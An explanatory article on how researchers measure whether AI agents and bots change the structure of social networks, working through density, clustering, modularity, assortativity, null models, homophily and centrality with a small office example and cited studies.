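# Measuring how AI agents change the structure of social networks

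## What does it mean for an AI agent to change a network rather than people's opinions?

To researchers, a social network is a set of people and the recorded relations between them, such as who follows whom on a platform, who works with whom, or who phones whom. Social network analysis studies the pattern of these relations. It goes back to the 1930s, when Jacob Moreno began drawing groups as diagrams he called sociograms.

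For most of their history, social networks have been made up of people or organisations of people. An AI agent is a program, now usually running on a large language model, that can write, reply and act without a person composing each message. These agents now hold accounts on social media, suggest wording to people who are chatting with each other, and answer questions that people might otherwise have asked a friend or colleague. Much of the worry about them concerns whether they change what people believe. Their effect on network structure is a separate matter, because someone can stop asking a colleague for help, or leave one discussion group for another, without changing her views.

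### Nodes, ties and the choice of what to record

Network researchers call the members of a network nodes and the recorded relations between them ties, or edges. A tie is directed if one member can have it to another without the reverse being true. *Topics in Social Network Analysis and Network Science* (O'Malley and Onnela, 2014) gives the example of friendship nominations. If a researcher asks pupils to name their friends, Anna may name Ben while Ben leaves Anna out. Following an account is also directed. Being coworkers or belonging to the same chat group is undirected, since it holds for both people or for neither.

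A researcher has to decide what counts as a tie and which way it points. For example, a retweet is one Twitter user's rebroadcast of another's post. *Exploring the effect of streamed social media data variations* (2021) notes that a study of information flow could draw the arrow from the post's author to the retweeter, while a study of status could draw it from the retweeter to the author, treating the retweet as a show of support.

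The same people can form quite different networks depending on which relation is mapped. Krackhardt and Hanson (1993), in *Informal Networks*, mapped relations at a California computer company by asking the staff whom they went to for advice and whom they trusted. One employee, whom they call Tom Harris, was at the centre of the advice network, and the chief executive put him in charge of a task force. Harris had only one tie in the trust network, and the task force deadlocked within two months. Even a map of one relation can depend on who answers the question. In a bank branch that Krackhardt and Hanson also studied, many tellers reported talking to their supervisor about work every day, but she reported talking to only half of them.

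Online, the accounts people follow tend to differ from the accounts they interact with. *Interactional and Informational Attention on Twitter* (2019) treats following as potential attention and retweeting as a sign that a post reached someone. Its follower network had about 69 million links among 905,112 accounts, while its retweet network had fewer than a million links among 428,404. *Out-of-Network Attention Dynamics on Bluesky* (Failla, Mesina and Rossetti, 2026) examines 173 million likes, reposts, replies and quotes from 2023 on Bluesky, a platform similar to Twitter. Only 62.3% went to an author the user already followed. Interacting with an unfollowed author usually did not lead to a follow. Among 22 million pairs in which a user first encountered an author this way, and no followed account had shared the post, 8.4% became follow ties within thirty days. A chatbot could therefore receive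 many replies and barely change the follow network.

Whether a network looks divided can depend on which ties researchers count. In *Political Polarization on Twitter*, Conover, Ratkiewicz and colleagues (2011) built two networks from the same 250,000 or so political tweets, posted in the run-up to the 2010 US midterm elections. The retweet network split into two camps, one 93% right-leaning and the other 80% left-leaning, while a single politically mixed cluster dominated the network of mentions and replies. Users retweeted their own side but also replied to the other. Anyone who reports that an AI agent has split or united a community therefore needs to say which ties they counted.

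### Three routes from an AI to the structure

An AI can participate in a network with an account or place of its own. Ammon News' *Threads users can now chat with Meta AI in their DMs* (2026) reports that Meta's assistant answers people in public posts on Threads, Meta's text-based platform, in some countries, much as the chatbot Grok does on X, and that users can mute @meta.ai like any other account. An AI participant is a node that collects ties. Because its replies are public, other people can read them and join in, and two strangers may meet in the discussion below a reply. Someone may also take the chatbot's answer and never get the one that another user would have written.

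An AI mediator shapes the messages people send each other without being a member of the network itself. For example, a phone offers a ready-made reply to a text and the user taps it. The message goes out under the user's name, and the record shows one person writing to another. The mediator can still change the network's structure, because how people talk affects whether others want to keep talking to them. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026) propose that suggestions alter what people write, that the tone of a conversation affects who stays in a group and who leaves, and that many such choices together change the network. They tested this in an experiment with text chats, where a tie meant belonging to the same discussion group.

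The remaining route is the private assistant. An employee who is stuck on a spreadsheet formula asks a chatbot instead of the colleague at the next desk. Platforms now build in such assistants too. On Threads, people can put questions to Meta's assistant in direct messages (Fielding, 2026, *All Threads users can now DM Meta AI*). No other member of the network sees the exchange. Any structural effect would come from a question that was never put to a person, which is hard to observe and easy to assume too quickly. The employee might have asked her colleague, but she might also have searched the web or given up, in which case the chatbot displaced nobody.

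Meta's assistant appears under two of these headings, as a participant in public threads and as a private assistant in direct messages. The same underlying model may take either route, depending on where a company places it. Recommendation algorithms, which rank posts and propose accounts to follow, also steer people towards one another, but they are older and don't converse. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on mixed groups of people and machines, leaves them out as background infrastructure. These algorithms still complicate studies of AI agents on a platform, since a feed ranking can change in the same month that a chatbot arrives.

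### Changing one's company and changing one's mind

Suppose eight people discuss a new tax in two groups of four. In each group, two people support the tax and two oppose it. If we count everyone in the same group as tied, there are twelve ties, six in each group, and only four of the twelve join people who agree.

If the supporters move into one group and the opponents into the other, all twelve ties join people who agree, although nobody has changed their mind. Sociologists call this selection, because people choose their ties partly by similarity. The same pattern results if everyone stays in their original group, but the two opponents in one group come to support the tax and the two supporters in the other come to oppose it. This is influence, because people changed their opinions while keeping the same ties.

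A pollster who asks all eight people for their opinions before and after will find no change in the case of selection. In the case of influence, four people give a new answer, but the totals are still four and four, so the pollster has to track individual answers to see the change. A study of attitudes can therefore miss a structural change entirely. Tests for persuasion could find no effect from an AI system that had changed who is connected to whom.

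Researchers can also mistake a change in opinions for a change in the network. Connected people can become more similar without any ties changing, so a researcher who sees only the final network, with its two groups of like-minded people, cannot tell whether changes in ties or in opinions produced them. To call a change structural, researchers need data on both ties and opinions at more than one time.

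*Neither influence nor selection* (Wang, Lizardo and Hachen, 2020) divides selection into positive and negative. In positive selection, people who already agree form a tie. In negative selection, ties between people who disagree are more likely to decay. An AI agent might affect only one of these. For example, a mediator that softens the tone of arguments could keep strained ties from decaying without creating new ones.

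The amount of selection among people, with no AI involved, varies with the trait and the setting. *The role of whole network analysis in understanding health behaviours*, a systematic review, reports selection in many studies, including a trial in which first-year college students kept up friendships with peers whose drinking habits resembled their own. In a study of political views, by contrast, Wang and his coauthors followed two cohorts of University of Notre Dame students over four semesters, using call and text records to measure ties and repeated surveys to measure views. The students' political orientation was mostly stable, and neither selection nor influence seemed to account for the changes that did occur. An earlier study that they cite had found influence but little selection. So there is no general rule about which process to expect when an AI enters a group.

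In the chat experiment by Huq and colleagues, the mix of opinions inside a group shifted mostly through selection, meaning that people moved between groups. Only 6.4% of participants changed their stance at any point in a session, while about a third changed groups after each round.

### The network with and without its AI accounts

When an AI has its own account, researchers can study both the whole network and the human-only network, which is what remains after they delete the AI accounts and all their ties. The two can lead to opposite conclusions about the AI's effect on network structure.

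Imagine two teams of five people. Everyone has a tie to everyone else in their own team, which makes twenty ties, and three more ties connect the teams. An AI account joins, and all ten people start replying to it. Over the following months, the three cross-team ties lapse. The human-only network now has twenty ties and is split into two separate pieces. But if the AI account is included, the network looks better connected than before, because it has thirty ties, up from twenty-three, and everyone is connected to everyone else in at most two steps.

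Both pictures are accurate. If the AI's replies are public and people read each other's comments beneath them, news may really pass between the teams that way. If each person's exchange with the AI is private, the two-step path still appears in the network, but no news passes along it. If the company withdrew the account, no link between the teams would remain. The whole network shows the AI's position, and the human-only network shows the ties people still have with each other, so a study that reports only one of them leaves out half of the result.

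On real platforms, the network of human ties can be very different from the whole network. Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026), in *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, examined Twitter at the height of the Black Lives Matter protests in June 2020. In the core of the retweet network, only about 12% of interactions were between two humans, and the rest involved at least one suspected bot (an automated account). Measures taken on that whole network would mostly have described the bots, so Li and her coauthors measured cohesion on human ties alone. The bots of 2020 were mostly much simpler than today's agents, yet the study still had to rely on software to estimate which accounts were bots. The human-only network therefore depends on how accurately accounts were labelled, and the share of core accounts labelled as bots ranged from 42% to 55% depending on how strict the cut-off was.

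The human-only network also differs from the one that would have existed without the AI. Tsvetkova and colleagues point out that people who know or suspect that machines are present may behave differently, and that watching machines interact can affect how people treat each other. Deleting the AI's node from the data does not undo these effects. In the example of the two teams, the human-only network shows that three ties disappeared, but not whether they would have ended anyway.

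In the other two routes, where the agent is a mediator or a private assistant, there is usually no node to delete. The recorded network contains only people, so researchers have to look for the effect in the ties between them. (A survey of who asks whom for advice could include the assistant as a node by allowing "a chatbot" as an answer.) Deleting the agents from a network such as Moltbook, by contrast, would leave nothing, because all its members are AI agents, according to *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026).

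### Fragmentation, centrality capture and homophily

Fragmentation, one of the three kinds of structural change that matter most here, means that a network splits into groups with few or no ties between them. This can happen without hostility. In one bank branch that Krackhardt and Hanson mapped, the staff had divided into two groups, one working peak and weekday hours and the other off-peak hours and Saturdays. The groups never clashed because they rarely met. Conover and colleagues remark that online communities are not necessarily a serious problem in themselves, but worry that members may stop encountering facts and arguments they would not have chosen.

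Centrality capture occurs when an AI account gains a disproportionate share of a network's ties, its attention, or the positions that bridge otherwise separate groups. A group that routes everything through one account depends on that account and on whoever runs it. But central bots can also be useful. Tsvetkova and her coauthors describe an experiment in which simple bots, acting with a little randomness from central positions, helped groups of people coordinate faster. The bots reduced conflicts even in interactions between humans. Tom Harris found that centrality in one kind of tie may not carry over to another.

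Homophily is the tendency of similar people to be tied to each other more often than they would be by chance. They may be similar in opinion, but also in age, occupation or language, and an AI agent could strengthen or weaken this tendency. O'Malley and Onnela note that extreme homophily becomes fragmentation, with a separate component for each kind of person. In less extreme cases, a network can have one without the other. The bank branch, for example, split by working hours, and the tellers on either side may have been much alike.

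Whether any of these changes is bad depends on what the network is for, and researchers judge them by different standards. Li and colleagues treat the loosening of close-knit activist clusters as damage because they think these clusters are what lets a movement survive between protests. Huq and her coauthors see clusters of people who agree as segregation, so they consider it an improvement when those clusters loosen. An AI agent that thinned out the ties within a close-knit, like-minded group could therefore score badly in Li's study and well in Huq's.

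## How are fragmentation and homophily measured?

Li and Huq judge networks by different standards and use different measures. Li and colleagues measure how many of the possible ties between human accounts exist and how often those ties close into triangles. Huq and colleagues measure how strongly ties tend to join people who share an opinion. A network small enough to check by hand shows how these measures work and why they can lead to different conclusions.

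Eight colleagues disagree about whether their office should move to another city. Alice, Boris, Carla and Dora are in favour, and Emil, Farid, Greta and Hugo are against. Everyone talks regularly to everyone else in their own camp, which makes six ties per camp. Carla also talks to Emil, and Dora to Farid, so the network has 14 ties.

### Components, density and clustering

A connected component is a set of people who can all reach each other along ties and have no ties to anyone outside the set. The eight colleagues form one component. In large networks, researchers usually report the share of members in the largest component, which falls when groups split off from it. The distance between two people is the smallest number of ties needed to get from one to the other. Alice and Greta are three ties apart, through Carla and Emil, and no pair is further apart.

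Density is the share of possible ties that exist. With $n$ people and $L$ ties, it is

$$D = \frac{2L}{n(n-1)}$$

Eight people could have 28 ties. The colleagues have 14, so their density is 0.5.

Local clustering is the share of a person's contacts who also know each other. If person $i$ has $k_i$ contacts, and $t_i$ ties exist among those contacts, then

$$c_i = \frac{2t_i}{k_i(k_i-1)}$$

Alice's three contacts all talk to one another, so her value is 1. Carla's four contacts make six pairs, but one of them, Emil, doesn't talk to the other three. Only three pairs have a tie, so Carla's value is 0.5. The average over all eight people is 0.75.

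Global clustering pools the whole network instead of averaging over people:

$$C = \frac{3 \times \text{number of triangles}}{\text{number of connected triples}}$$

A connected triple is a person together with two of her contacts. The office has 8 triangles and 36 connected triples, so $C$ is 0.667. This is lower than 0.75 because people with more contacts, such as Carla, belong to more triples and so count for more. The version a study uses is worth checking. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) reports an "average clustering coefficient", but the formula it gives is the global one.

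Reciprocity applies only to directed ties. It is the share of those ties that go both ways:

$$R = \frac{\text{directed ties that are returned}}{\text{all directed ties}}$$

If the ties in the office are messages and everyone writes back, there are 28 directed ties and reciprocity is 1. If Emil stopped answering Carla but she kept writing, 26 of the remaining 27 ties would be returned, and reciprocity would be 0.963.

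### Ties within and between camps

None of these measures takes any notice of opinions. The simplest one that does is the E-I index, which subtracts the ties inside groups ($I$) from the ties between groups ($E$) and divides by the total:

$$EI = \frac{E-I}{E+I}$$

The index runs from −1, when all ties are internal, to +1, when all are external. In the office it is (2 − 12)/14, or −0.714. This name, too, is used for more than one formula. An appendix to *Separating Polarization from Noise* (Salloum, Chen and Kivelä, 2021) defines the index as external ties divided by internal ones, which would give 2/12, or 0.167, for the same office.

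Modularity compares the ties inside groups with the number that chance would put there. In the form that Fortunato and Barthélemy use in *Resolution limit in community detection*, it is

$$Q = \sum_{s} \left[ \frac{l_s}{L} - \left( \frac{d_s}{2L} \right)^2 \right]$$

where $l_s$ is the number of ties inside group $s$ and $d_s$ adds up the number of ties that each of its members has. The supporters have 6 of the 14 ties among themselves, a share of 0.429. They also hold 14 of the network's 28 tie ends. If all the ends were joined at random, about a half times a half of the ties, or 0.25, would fall inside their camp. The surplus is 0.179, and the opponents have the same, so the modularity of the office is 0.357.

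Assortativity rescales this surplus so that its maximum is 1. Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, defines it for categories as

$$r = \frac{S - S_0}{1 - S_0}$$

Here $S$ is the share of ties that join two members of the same category, and $S_0$ is the share expected by chance. $S_0$ is calculated by multiplying the share of ties that start in each category by the share that end there, then adding the products. In an undirected network, a category's two shares are equal. The numerator is the modularity, and the denominator is the highest value modularity could take given those shares. For the office, $r$ is 0.357/0.5, or 0.714. This equals the E-I index with its sign reversed only because the two camps are equal in size and activity.

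The minimum of the assortativity coefficient can be higher than −1. With four equal categories, it is −0.33, because random ties would mostly join unlike people, so a network with no ties within categories is not far from random. Newman calculates a coefficient of 0.621 for race among heterosexual partners in a 1992 San Francisco survey.

For numerical opinions, he uses the ordinary correlation coefficient between the values at the two ends of each tie:

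$$r = \frac{\langle xy \rangle - \langle x \rangle \langle y \rangle}{\sigma_x \sigma_y}$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the values at the two ends of a tie, the angle brackets mean an average over all ties, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations at each end. An undirected tie counts once in each direction. Suppose the colleagues rate the move from 1 (strongly in favour) to 7 (strongly against). Alice and Boris choose 1, Carla and Dora 3, Emil and Farid 5, and Greta and Hugo 7. The correlation is then 0.677. If the two cross ties joined the people at the extremes instead, Alice with Greta and Boris with Hugo, it would fall to 0.333. The categorical measure would be 0.714 in both cases, since it counts a tie between moderates and a tie between extremes alike.

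The usefulness of each measure depends on how a study defines a tie. Huq and her coauthors count everyone in the same chat room as connected, so their network always consists of separate, completely clustered rooms. They could therefore learn almost nothing about polarisation from components or clustering. They use assortativity by opinion, which can change whenever someone switches rooms.

### The same office with an AI account

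The company now adds an AI account to the office chat, and all eight people start talking to it. Carla and Emil stop talking to each other, and so do Dora and Farid. Nobody's opinion changes.

| Measure | Before | After, AI included | After, people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties | 14 | 20 | 12 |
| Components | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Longest shortest path | 3 | 2 | no path between camps |
| Density | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
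| Mean local clustering | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Global clustering | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1 |
| E-I index | −0.714 | −0.2 | −1 |
| Modularity | 0.357 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Assortativity (for or against) | 0.714 | 0.375 | 1 |

The office looks closer and less divided when the AI is included, but the people alone have split into two groups. The figures in the middle column also depend on how the researcher labels the AI. The table treats it as its own category, which gives an assortativity of 0.375. If the AI's answers leaned towards the move and a researcher counted it as a supporter, assortativity would be 0.583. Assortativity appears to fall with either label, while among people it rises to its maximum.

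Human-only clustering also rises, because the two lapsed ties belonged to no triangle and removing them leaves only the closed camps. By this measure the office has become more cohesive, even though assortativity shows that it has become more segregated. Although the camps are completely separated, the numerical correlation between opinions rises only from 0.677 to 0.733, because people within each camp still differ in how strongly they feel.

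The AI account can also lower reciprocity, the share of directed ties that are returned. If people follow the account and it follows nobody back, 24 of 32 directed ties are returned, so reciprocity falls from 1 to 0.75, though it is still 1 among the people.

### Size, density and skewed averages

Density depends heavily on the size of the network. If everyone has ten contacts, density is about 0.1 in a community of 100 people and 0.001 in one of 10,000. When people leave a network, there are fewer possible pairs, so density can rise without anyone gaining a contact. In the Black Lives Matter data, density among human accounts rose from 5.6 to 9.0 per 100,000 possible ties after the protest peak, when only about 60% of the human users were still appearing in retweets. This sensitivity to size is one reason to follow the same people over time, as Li and her coauthors did in their main analysis.

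Very small networks have the opposite problem, because one or two ties can change a measure a lot. Newman estimates the error of assortativity by removing each tie in turn, recalculating, and adding up the squared changes. For the office before the AI arrived, this gives a standard error of about 0.20. The increase from 0.714 to 1 is less than 1.5 standard errors, so a single office of eight would be weak evidence of a systematic change, and a study of small groups needs many of them.

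An average can also fail to describe most users. Li and colleagues found a mean local clustering of 0.055 among human users at the protest peak, but the median was 0. At least half the users therefore had no two contacts who were connected to each other, and the mean came entirely from the minority who did. A fall in the mean could come from lower clustering in that minority alone.

The same happens with assortativity. In *Multiscale mixing patterns in networks*, Peel, Delvenne and Lambiotte (2017) constructed five networks, each with 40 nodes, 160 ties and an assortativity of exactly 0. In one, the nodes mixed evenly throughout. In others, strongly assortative regions cancelled out strongly disassortative ones. To detect such differences, they calculated a local assortativity for each node from random walks that keep returning to it, so that nearby ties count most. In Facebook data from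 100 American universities, they found four with nearly the same overall assortativity by dormitory, about 0.13, but quite different distributions of local assortativity. In all four, the most assortative students were mainly first-years, who had made friends where they lived. An AI agent that divided one department of a company and brought another together could likewise leave the company-wide figure unchanged.

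### When an algorithm has to find the groups

Unlike in the office example, the camps on a large platform often aren't known from people's opinions. Researchers then use an algorithm to look for the division with the highest modularity, but this method has its own problems.

Modularity can hide small groups, a problem Fortunato and Barthélemy call its resolution limit. In their example, 30 groups of five people form a ring. Everyone is tied to everyone else in their group, and a single tie joins each group to the next. Treating each group as its own community gives a modularity of 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups into 15 pairs raises it to 0.888, so an algorithm that maximises modularity fails to find the 30 groups.

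*The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) gives the general condition. Merging two groups raises modularity whenever the number of ties between them exceeds $d_1 d_2 / 2L$, the number expected by chance. In the office before the AI arrived, we would expect seven ties between the camps by chance and there are only two, so the camps stay separate. If the same eight people and their 14 ties are part of a company-wide network with 50 ties, the expected number drops to 1.96, and the two camps count as one community. So if a platform grows after an AI agent arrives, its smaller communities may seem to merge even if the ties within and between them haven't changed.

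Some versions of modularity have a resolution parameter that controls whether the algorithm looks for smaller or larger groups. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, found that adjusting it doesn't solve the problem when communities differ widely in size. The method merges small groups at low settings and breaks up large ones at high settings, and no setting avoided both errors in their test networks.

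The results can also be unstable. Good and colleagues consider a network of 20 loosely connected groups of equal weight. Wrongly merging two of them lowers modularity by at most 0.005, and there are at least 524,288 ways to merge neighbouring groups. An algorithm can therefore return very different groupings with almost the same score. The popular Louvain algorithm, which moves one node at a time when this raises modularity, can give different answers depending on the order in which it visits the nodes, as *Quantum Community Detection for Data Analysis* (2026) explains. Getting the same answer repeatedly doesn't guarantee a good grouping either. *Quality, Stability, and Selection* (2026) describes a procedure that gave largely the same result from 20 random starts while placing 80% of the nodes in a single community.

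Modularity scores are also hard to compare between networks. The maximum for $m$ separate groups of equal weight is $1 - 1/m$, so the office's 0.5 after the split is the highest score possible for two such groups, whereas ten would score 0.9. Scores also depend on the algorithm. *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas* (2026) ran two algorithms on the same citation networks and got clearly different levels of modularity, though the trends over time mostly agreed. Comparing scores before and after a change with one algorithm is therefore safer than comparing levels across studies.

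Li and her coauthors avoided part of this problem by detecting communities once, at the protest peak, and then measuring how ties changed inside those same communities. But only 542 of the 677 communities in their sample could still be traced afterwards.

### Null models

A network can look divided by accident. For example, eight people could have three ties each, as in the office after the split, but be arranged like the corners of a cube. This network has no camps, but an algorithm told to find two groups will still return two. If it splits the cube into its top and bottom faces, 8 of the 12 ties fall inside the groups and modularity is 0.167.

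Researchers test whether a network is more divided than chance by comparing it with a null model. They keep some features of the observed network, shuffle everything else many times, and measure each shuffled version. The simplest null model keeps only the number of people and ties. The configuration model also keeps each person's number of ties, and is the usual choice when a few accounts have very many ties. The result depends on which features the researchers keep.

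Salloum and colleagues tested eight common polarisation scores this way, including modularity and the E-I index, using 203 Twitter networks in which a tie meant that one user had retweeted another on a given topic. All eight scores were high on random networks about as sparse as real ones, and fell as the average number of ties per person rose. An intervention that makes people more active could therefore lower a raw score. For example, a chatbot that got people to reply to each other more often, regardless of which group they belonged to, could seem to have reduced polarisation.

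The Random Walk Controversy score picks the best-connected accounts in each camp and runs random walks along the ties until they reach one of these accounts. If $p_{AB}$ is the probability that a walk ending in camp B started in camp A, and the other terms follow the same pattern, the score is $p_{AA}p_{BB} - p_{AB}p_{BA}$. A Twitter discussion of a British election debate in 2015 scored 0.57, and a Finnish discussion under the hashtag #translaw scored 0.68, so the Finnish one seems more polarised. But when the ties were shuffled with the configuration model, which keeps each account's number of ties, the British network still scored 0.27 on average and the Finnish one 0.74. The Finnish network scored high because walks reached its hubs before they could leave the camp where they began. An AI account with a very large following could raise the score in the same way.

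Salloum and colleagues propose subtracting the average score of the shuffled networks:

$$X_{\text{corrected}} = X - \mu$$

where $X$ is the score of the observed network and $\mu$ is the average over its shuffled versions. The British discussion then scores 0.30 and the Finnish one −0.06, which reverses their order. A second version divides the difference by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the shuffled scores, to show how unusual the result is:

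$$X_{\text{standardised}} = \frac{X - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The standardised version is less suited to comparing networks of different sizes, because even a slight division in a large network can be very unlikely to arise by chance.

Subtraction was tested by comparing raw and corrected scores with labels based on reading the tweets. These labels marked about 47% of the networks as polarised. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the raw scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.53. Subtraction improved them by 38% to 220%, and every corrected score was better than the best raw one. The simple E-I index did about as well as much more complex measures. The case for correcting the scores seems strong, but the size of the gain may not carry over to workplaces or group chats, because all the networks came from Twitter and the labels are themselves a judgement about what people wrote.

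Preti, Riondato and colleagues (2025), in *DSP*, object to making the correction afterwards. Different null models give different baselines, and it is unclear whether people should keep their camp labels during the shuffling or the algorithm should look for new camps each time, as Salloum's team did. Preti and colleagues instead designed a score whose expected value is zero when ties and labels are both random. The score is based on how likely it is, for each person, that information reaching her started in her own camp rather than the other.

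In studies of AI agents, it is fairly natural to keep each person's opinion fixed while reshuffling the ties if the opinions come from a survey. If an algorithm found the camps, it should be rerun on every shuffled network, because the correction is meant to remove its tendency to find camps in any network. Bal and Bojanowski (2026), whose software package *netseg* computes such measures, warn against subtracting chance twice, because some scores, such as modularity with fixed labels, already contain a baseline. Modularity with detected camps still needs the correction, as the cube shows.

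The configuration model keeps every account's number of ties fixed, including the AI's, so it can't be used to test whether the AI has unusually many. In the office, the AI has a tie to all eight people, so it also has a tie to all eight in every shuffled version. The comparison can still show whether the remaining ties are unusually divided.

### Choice and availability

Suppose 90% of a forum's members support a policy and everybody picks contacts at random, regardless of opinion. On average, 82% of the ties will join people who agree, and the E-I index will be −0.64. In an evenly split forum, random choice gives an index of about 0. *Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities* (Sajjadi, Martin-Gutierrez and Karimi, 2024) calls the pattern in the recorded ties "outcome homophily". The part that comes from preferring similar people is "choice homophily", and the part that would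 arise from group sizes alone is "baseline homophily".

Assortativity passes this test, since it is 0 when people mix at random. But once people have a preference, it too depends on group sizes. Karimi and Oliveira (2022), in *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks*, simulated networks with a fixed, strong preference for one's own group. Assortativity was 0.6 when the groups were equal and fell towards 0 as the minority shrank. They propose dividing each share of ties by the sizes of the two groups involved before applying Newman's formula. Between 1980 and 2010, the share of women among computer scientists who publish together rose from 11% to 21%. Assortativity by gender roughly doubled, to 0.10, but the adjusted figure stayed near 0.15, so the increase may not reflect growing separation. Both versions can still be 0 if a minority strongly prefers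 its own members and the majority equally strongly prefers the minority.

Availability depends on how many ties a group's members form as well as on the group's size, so a writing assistant that made one group more talkative could change everyone's mix of contacts. Sajjadi and colleagues therefore hold fixed the number of tie ends that belong to each group and estimate the strength of preference, $h$, that best explains the number of cross ties. A value of 0.5 means indifference, and 1 means ties only within one's own group. For the office before the AI arrived, $h$ is about 0.86.

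Pupils' preference for similar friends and the share of similar friends they have can move in opposite directions. *Contact, conflict, or opportunity?* (Cartier van Dissel, Lintner and colleagues, 2026) examined friendships among nearly 5,000 pupils in 228 Czech classrooms. The share of same-gender friends was lower in classes where the other gender made up a larger share of pupils. The study also estimated the probability that a pupil would pick a same-gender classmate when choosing between one boy and one girl, allowing for the fact that each friend named leaves fewer classmates to choose from. This probability was about 0.82 in a balanced class and higher where the other gender was more numerous. Pupils in those classes had more friends of the other gender because there were more of them to befriend, even though the preference for their own gender was stronger. For ethnicity and family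 background, preference barely varied with the make-up of the class, though few classrooms had many non-Czech pupils. Each class was also observed only once, so the results compare different classes rather than track changes within one.

A public chatbot mainly changes who is available to talk to, while an AI mediator may change whom people choose to keep talking to. Both could produce the same increase in ties between groups, but new meetings might stop as soon as the chatbot was removed, whereas a changed willingness to talk might last longer.

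To tell the two apart, researchers need a record of the people each person could have approached, as well as those they did. This is fairly simple in the experiment by Huq and her coauthors, because participants chose among a handful of rooms. For each session, the team also picked the topic on which opinions were most evenly spread, which made a very lopsided group less likely. On an open platform, the feed determines much of what people see, and the data usually don't include the people someone could have met. *Observed choices and underlying opportunities* (2008) suggests comparing many networks with minorities of different sizes. If everyone meets at random, preference should matter less as a minority shrinks, because its members rarely come across each other. Strong homophily in a tiny minority therefore points to meetings that weren't random.

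It is not always clear whether homophily comes from choice or from limited opportunity. *Inequality's Economic and Social Roots* (2025) gives the example of someone who attends a university full of people like herself. She may have had few others to befriend once she arrived, but she may also have chosen the university because its students were like her. The same problem arises when someone joins a group chat because its AI assistant shares her politics.

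## How can one tell whether an AI account has become central?

An AI account can be central to a network in one way and marginal in another, so researchers use several measures of centrality. The office of eight shows how they differ. After the AI account joins and the two ties between the camps lapse, the network has 20 ties, with six inside each camp and eight to the AI.

### Being addressed, bridging, being seen and being needed

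Degree is the number of ties a node has. The AI has 8, and each person has 4, three to colleagues in the same camp and one to the AI. The 20 ties have 40 ends, and the AI has 8 of them, or a fifth. For directed ties, researchers separate in-degree, the number of accounts that address a node, from out-degree, the number it addresses. A high in-degree means that many people turn to the account, but not that they accept the answer or that anyone else sees it.

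Betweenness measures bridging. It counts how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others:

$$b_i = \sum_{s<t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(i)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

Here $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths between $s$ and $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(i)$ is the number of those that pass through $i$. Of the 28 pairs of people in the office, 16 consist of a supporter and an opponent of the move. The only shortest path between the two people in each of these pairs runs through the AI, so its betweenness is 16, and everyone else's is 0. An account in this position can pass on, withhold or change news.

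PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages, comes closer to being seen. Imagine a reader who moves from account to account. With probability $d$, usually 0.85, she follows a random tie from where she is, and otherwise she jumps to a random account. PageRank is the share of her time that she spends at each account:

$$p_i = \frac{1-d}{n} + d \sum_{j \to i} \frac{p_j}{k_j}$$

where $n$ is the number of accounts, the sum covers every account $j$ with a tie to $i$, and $k_j$ is the number of ties leading out of $j$. The AI scores 0.19 and each person 0.10, which is nearly the same as their shares of the tie ends. The two measures separate more when ties are directed, because a mention by a widely read account then counts for more than a mention by an account that nobody reads.

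The Gini coefficient describes how unequally attention is spread over the whole network:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

where $x_i$ is the attention that account $i$ receives and $\bar{x}$ is the average. It is 0 if everyone receives the same amount and approaches 1 if a single account in a large network receives everything. If we count ties, the coefficient rises only from 0.07 before the AI arrives to 0.09 afterwards. But suppose each person sends the AI ten messages a week and sends one to each colleague in the same camp. The AI then receives 80 of the 104 messages that people send, and the coefficient is 0.66. Among the people alone it is 0 by either count. A study of attention therefore needs to count messages or views as well as ties, and to report the AI's own share, since the coefficient doesn't reveal which account is on top.

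The removal test shows whether a network depends on an account to stay connected. Researchers delete the account and all its ties, then see who can still reach whom. Without the AI, the office splits into two groups of four, and only 12 of the 28 pairs can still reach each other. Before the AI arrived, the office would have stayed connected whichever person left.

| Measure | What it stands for | Carla before | Carla after | AI account |
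|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | being addressed | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Betweenness | bridging | 4.5 of 21 pairs | 0 of 28 pairs | 16 of 28 pairs |
| PageRank | being seen | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Groups left after removal | being needed | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Carla has four ties before and after, because she has replaced her tie to Emil with one to the AI. Tracking only degree would not show that she no longer connects the camps.

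An AI account can also bridge many pairs of people without being needed to keep them connected. If Carla and Emil had kept talking, the AI's betweenness would still be 12, since it would be on the only shortest path for nine pairs and on one of two shortest paths for six more. Yet removing it would disconnect nobody, because people stay connected as long as any path remains between them, even one too long to count toward betweenness.

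The removal test is a calculation and not a forecast. If the company really withdrew the AI, Carla might start talking to Emil again.

### Bots before chatbots

Well before language models could hold a conversation, researchers asked whether automated accounts were central. *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events* (González-Bailón and De Domenico, 2021) examines Twitter during the 2018 Yellow Vests protests in France (about 880,000 users) and the 2017 Catalan independence referendum (about 630,000 users). It measures centrality by the number of retweets an account received.

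A classifier labelled about four in ten accounts as unverified bots and about six in ten as human. Fewer than 1% behaved like bots but had Twitter's verification badge. These belonged to news organisations, journalists and public figures, and González-Bailón and De Domenico call them "media" accounts. To see what chance would produce, they shuffled the labels among the accounts without changing the retweet network. Unverified bots retweeted others more than chance predicted, but this activity did not make them central. Media accounts received far more retweets than chance predicted, and they remained much more central after adjustment for followers and activity. Unverified bots were only slightly more central than humans.

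The classifier therefore identified both of the groups contrasted in the title as automated. They differed in whether they had a recognised identity, so automation alone seems a poor guide to centrality. The result also depends on the classifier, which may be less accurate on accounts unlike those it was trained on.

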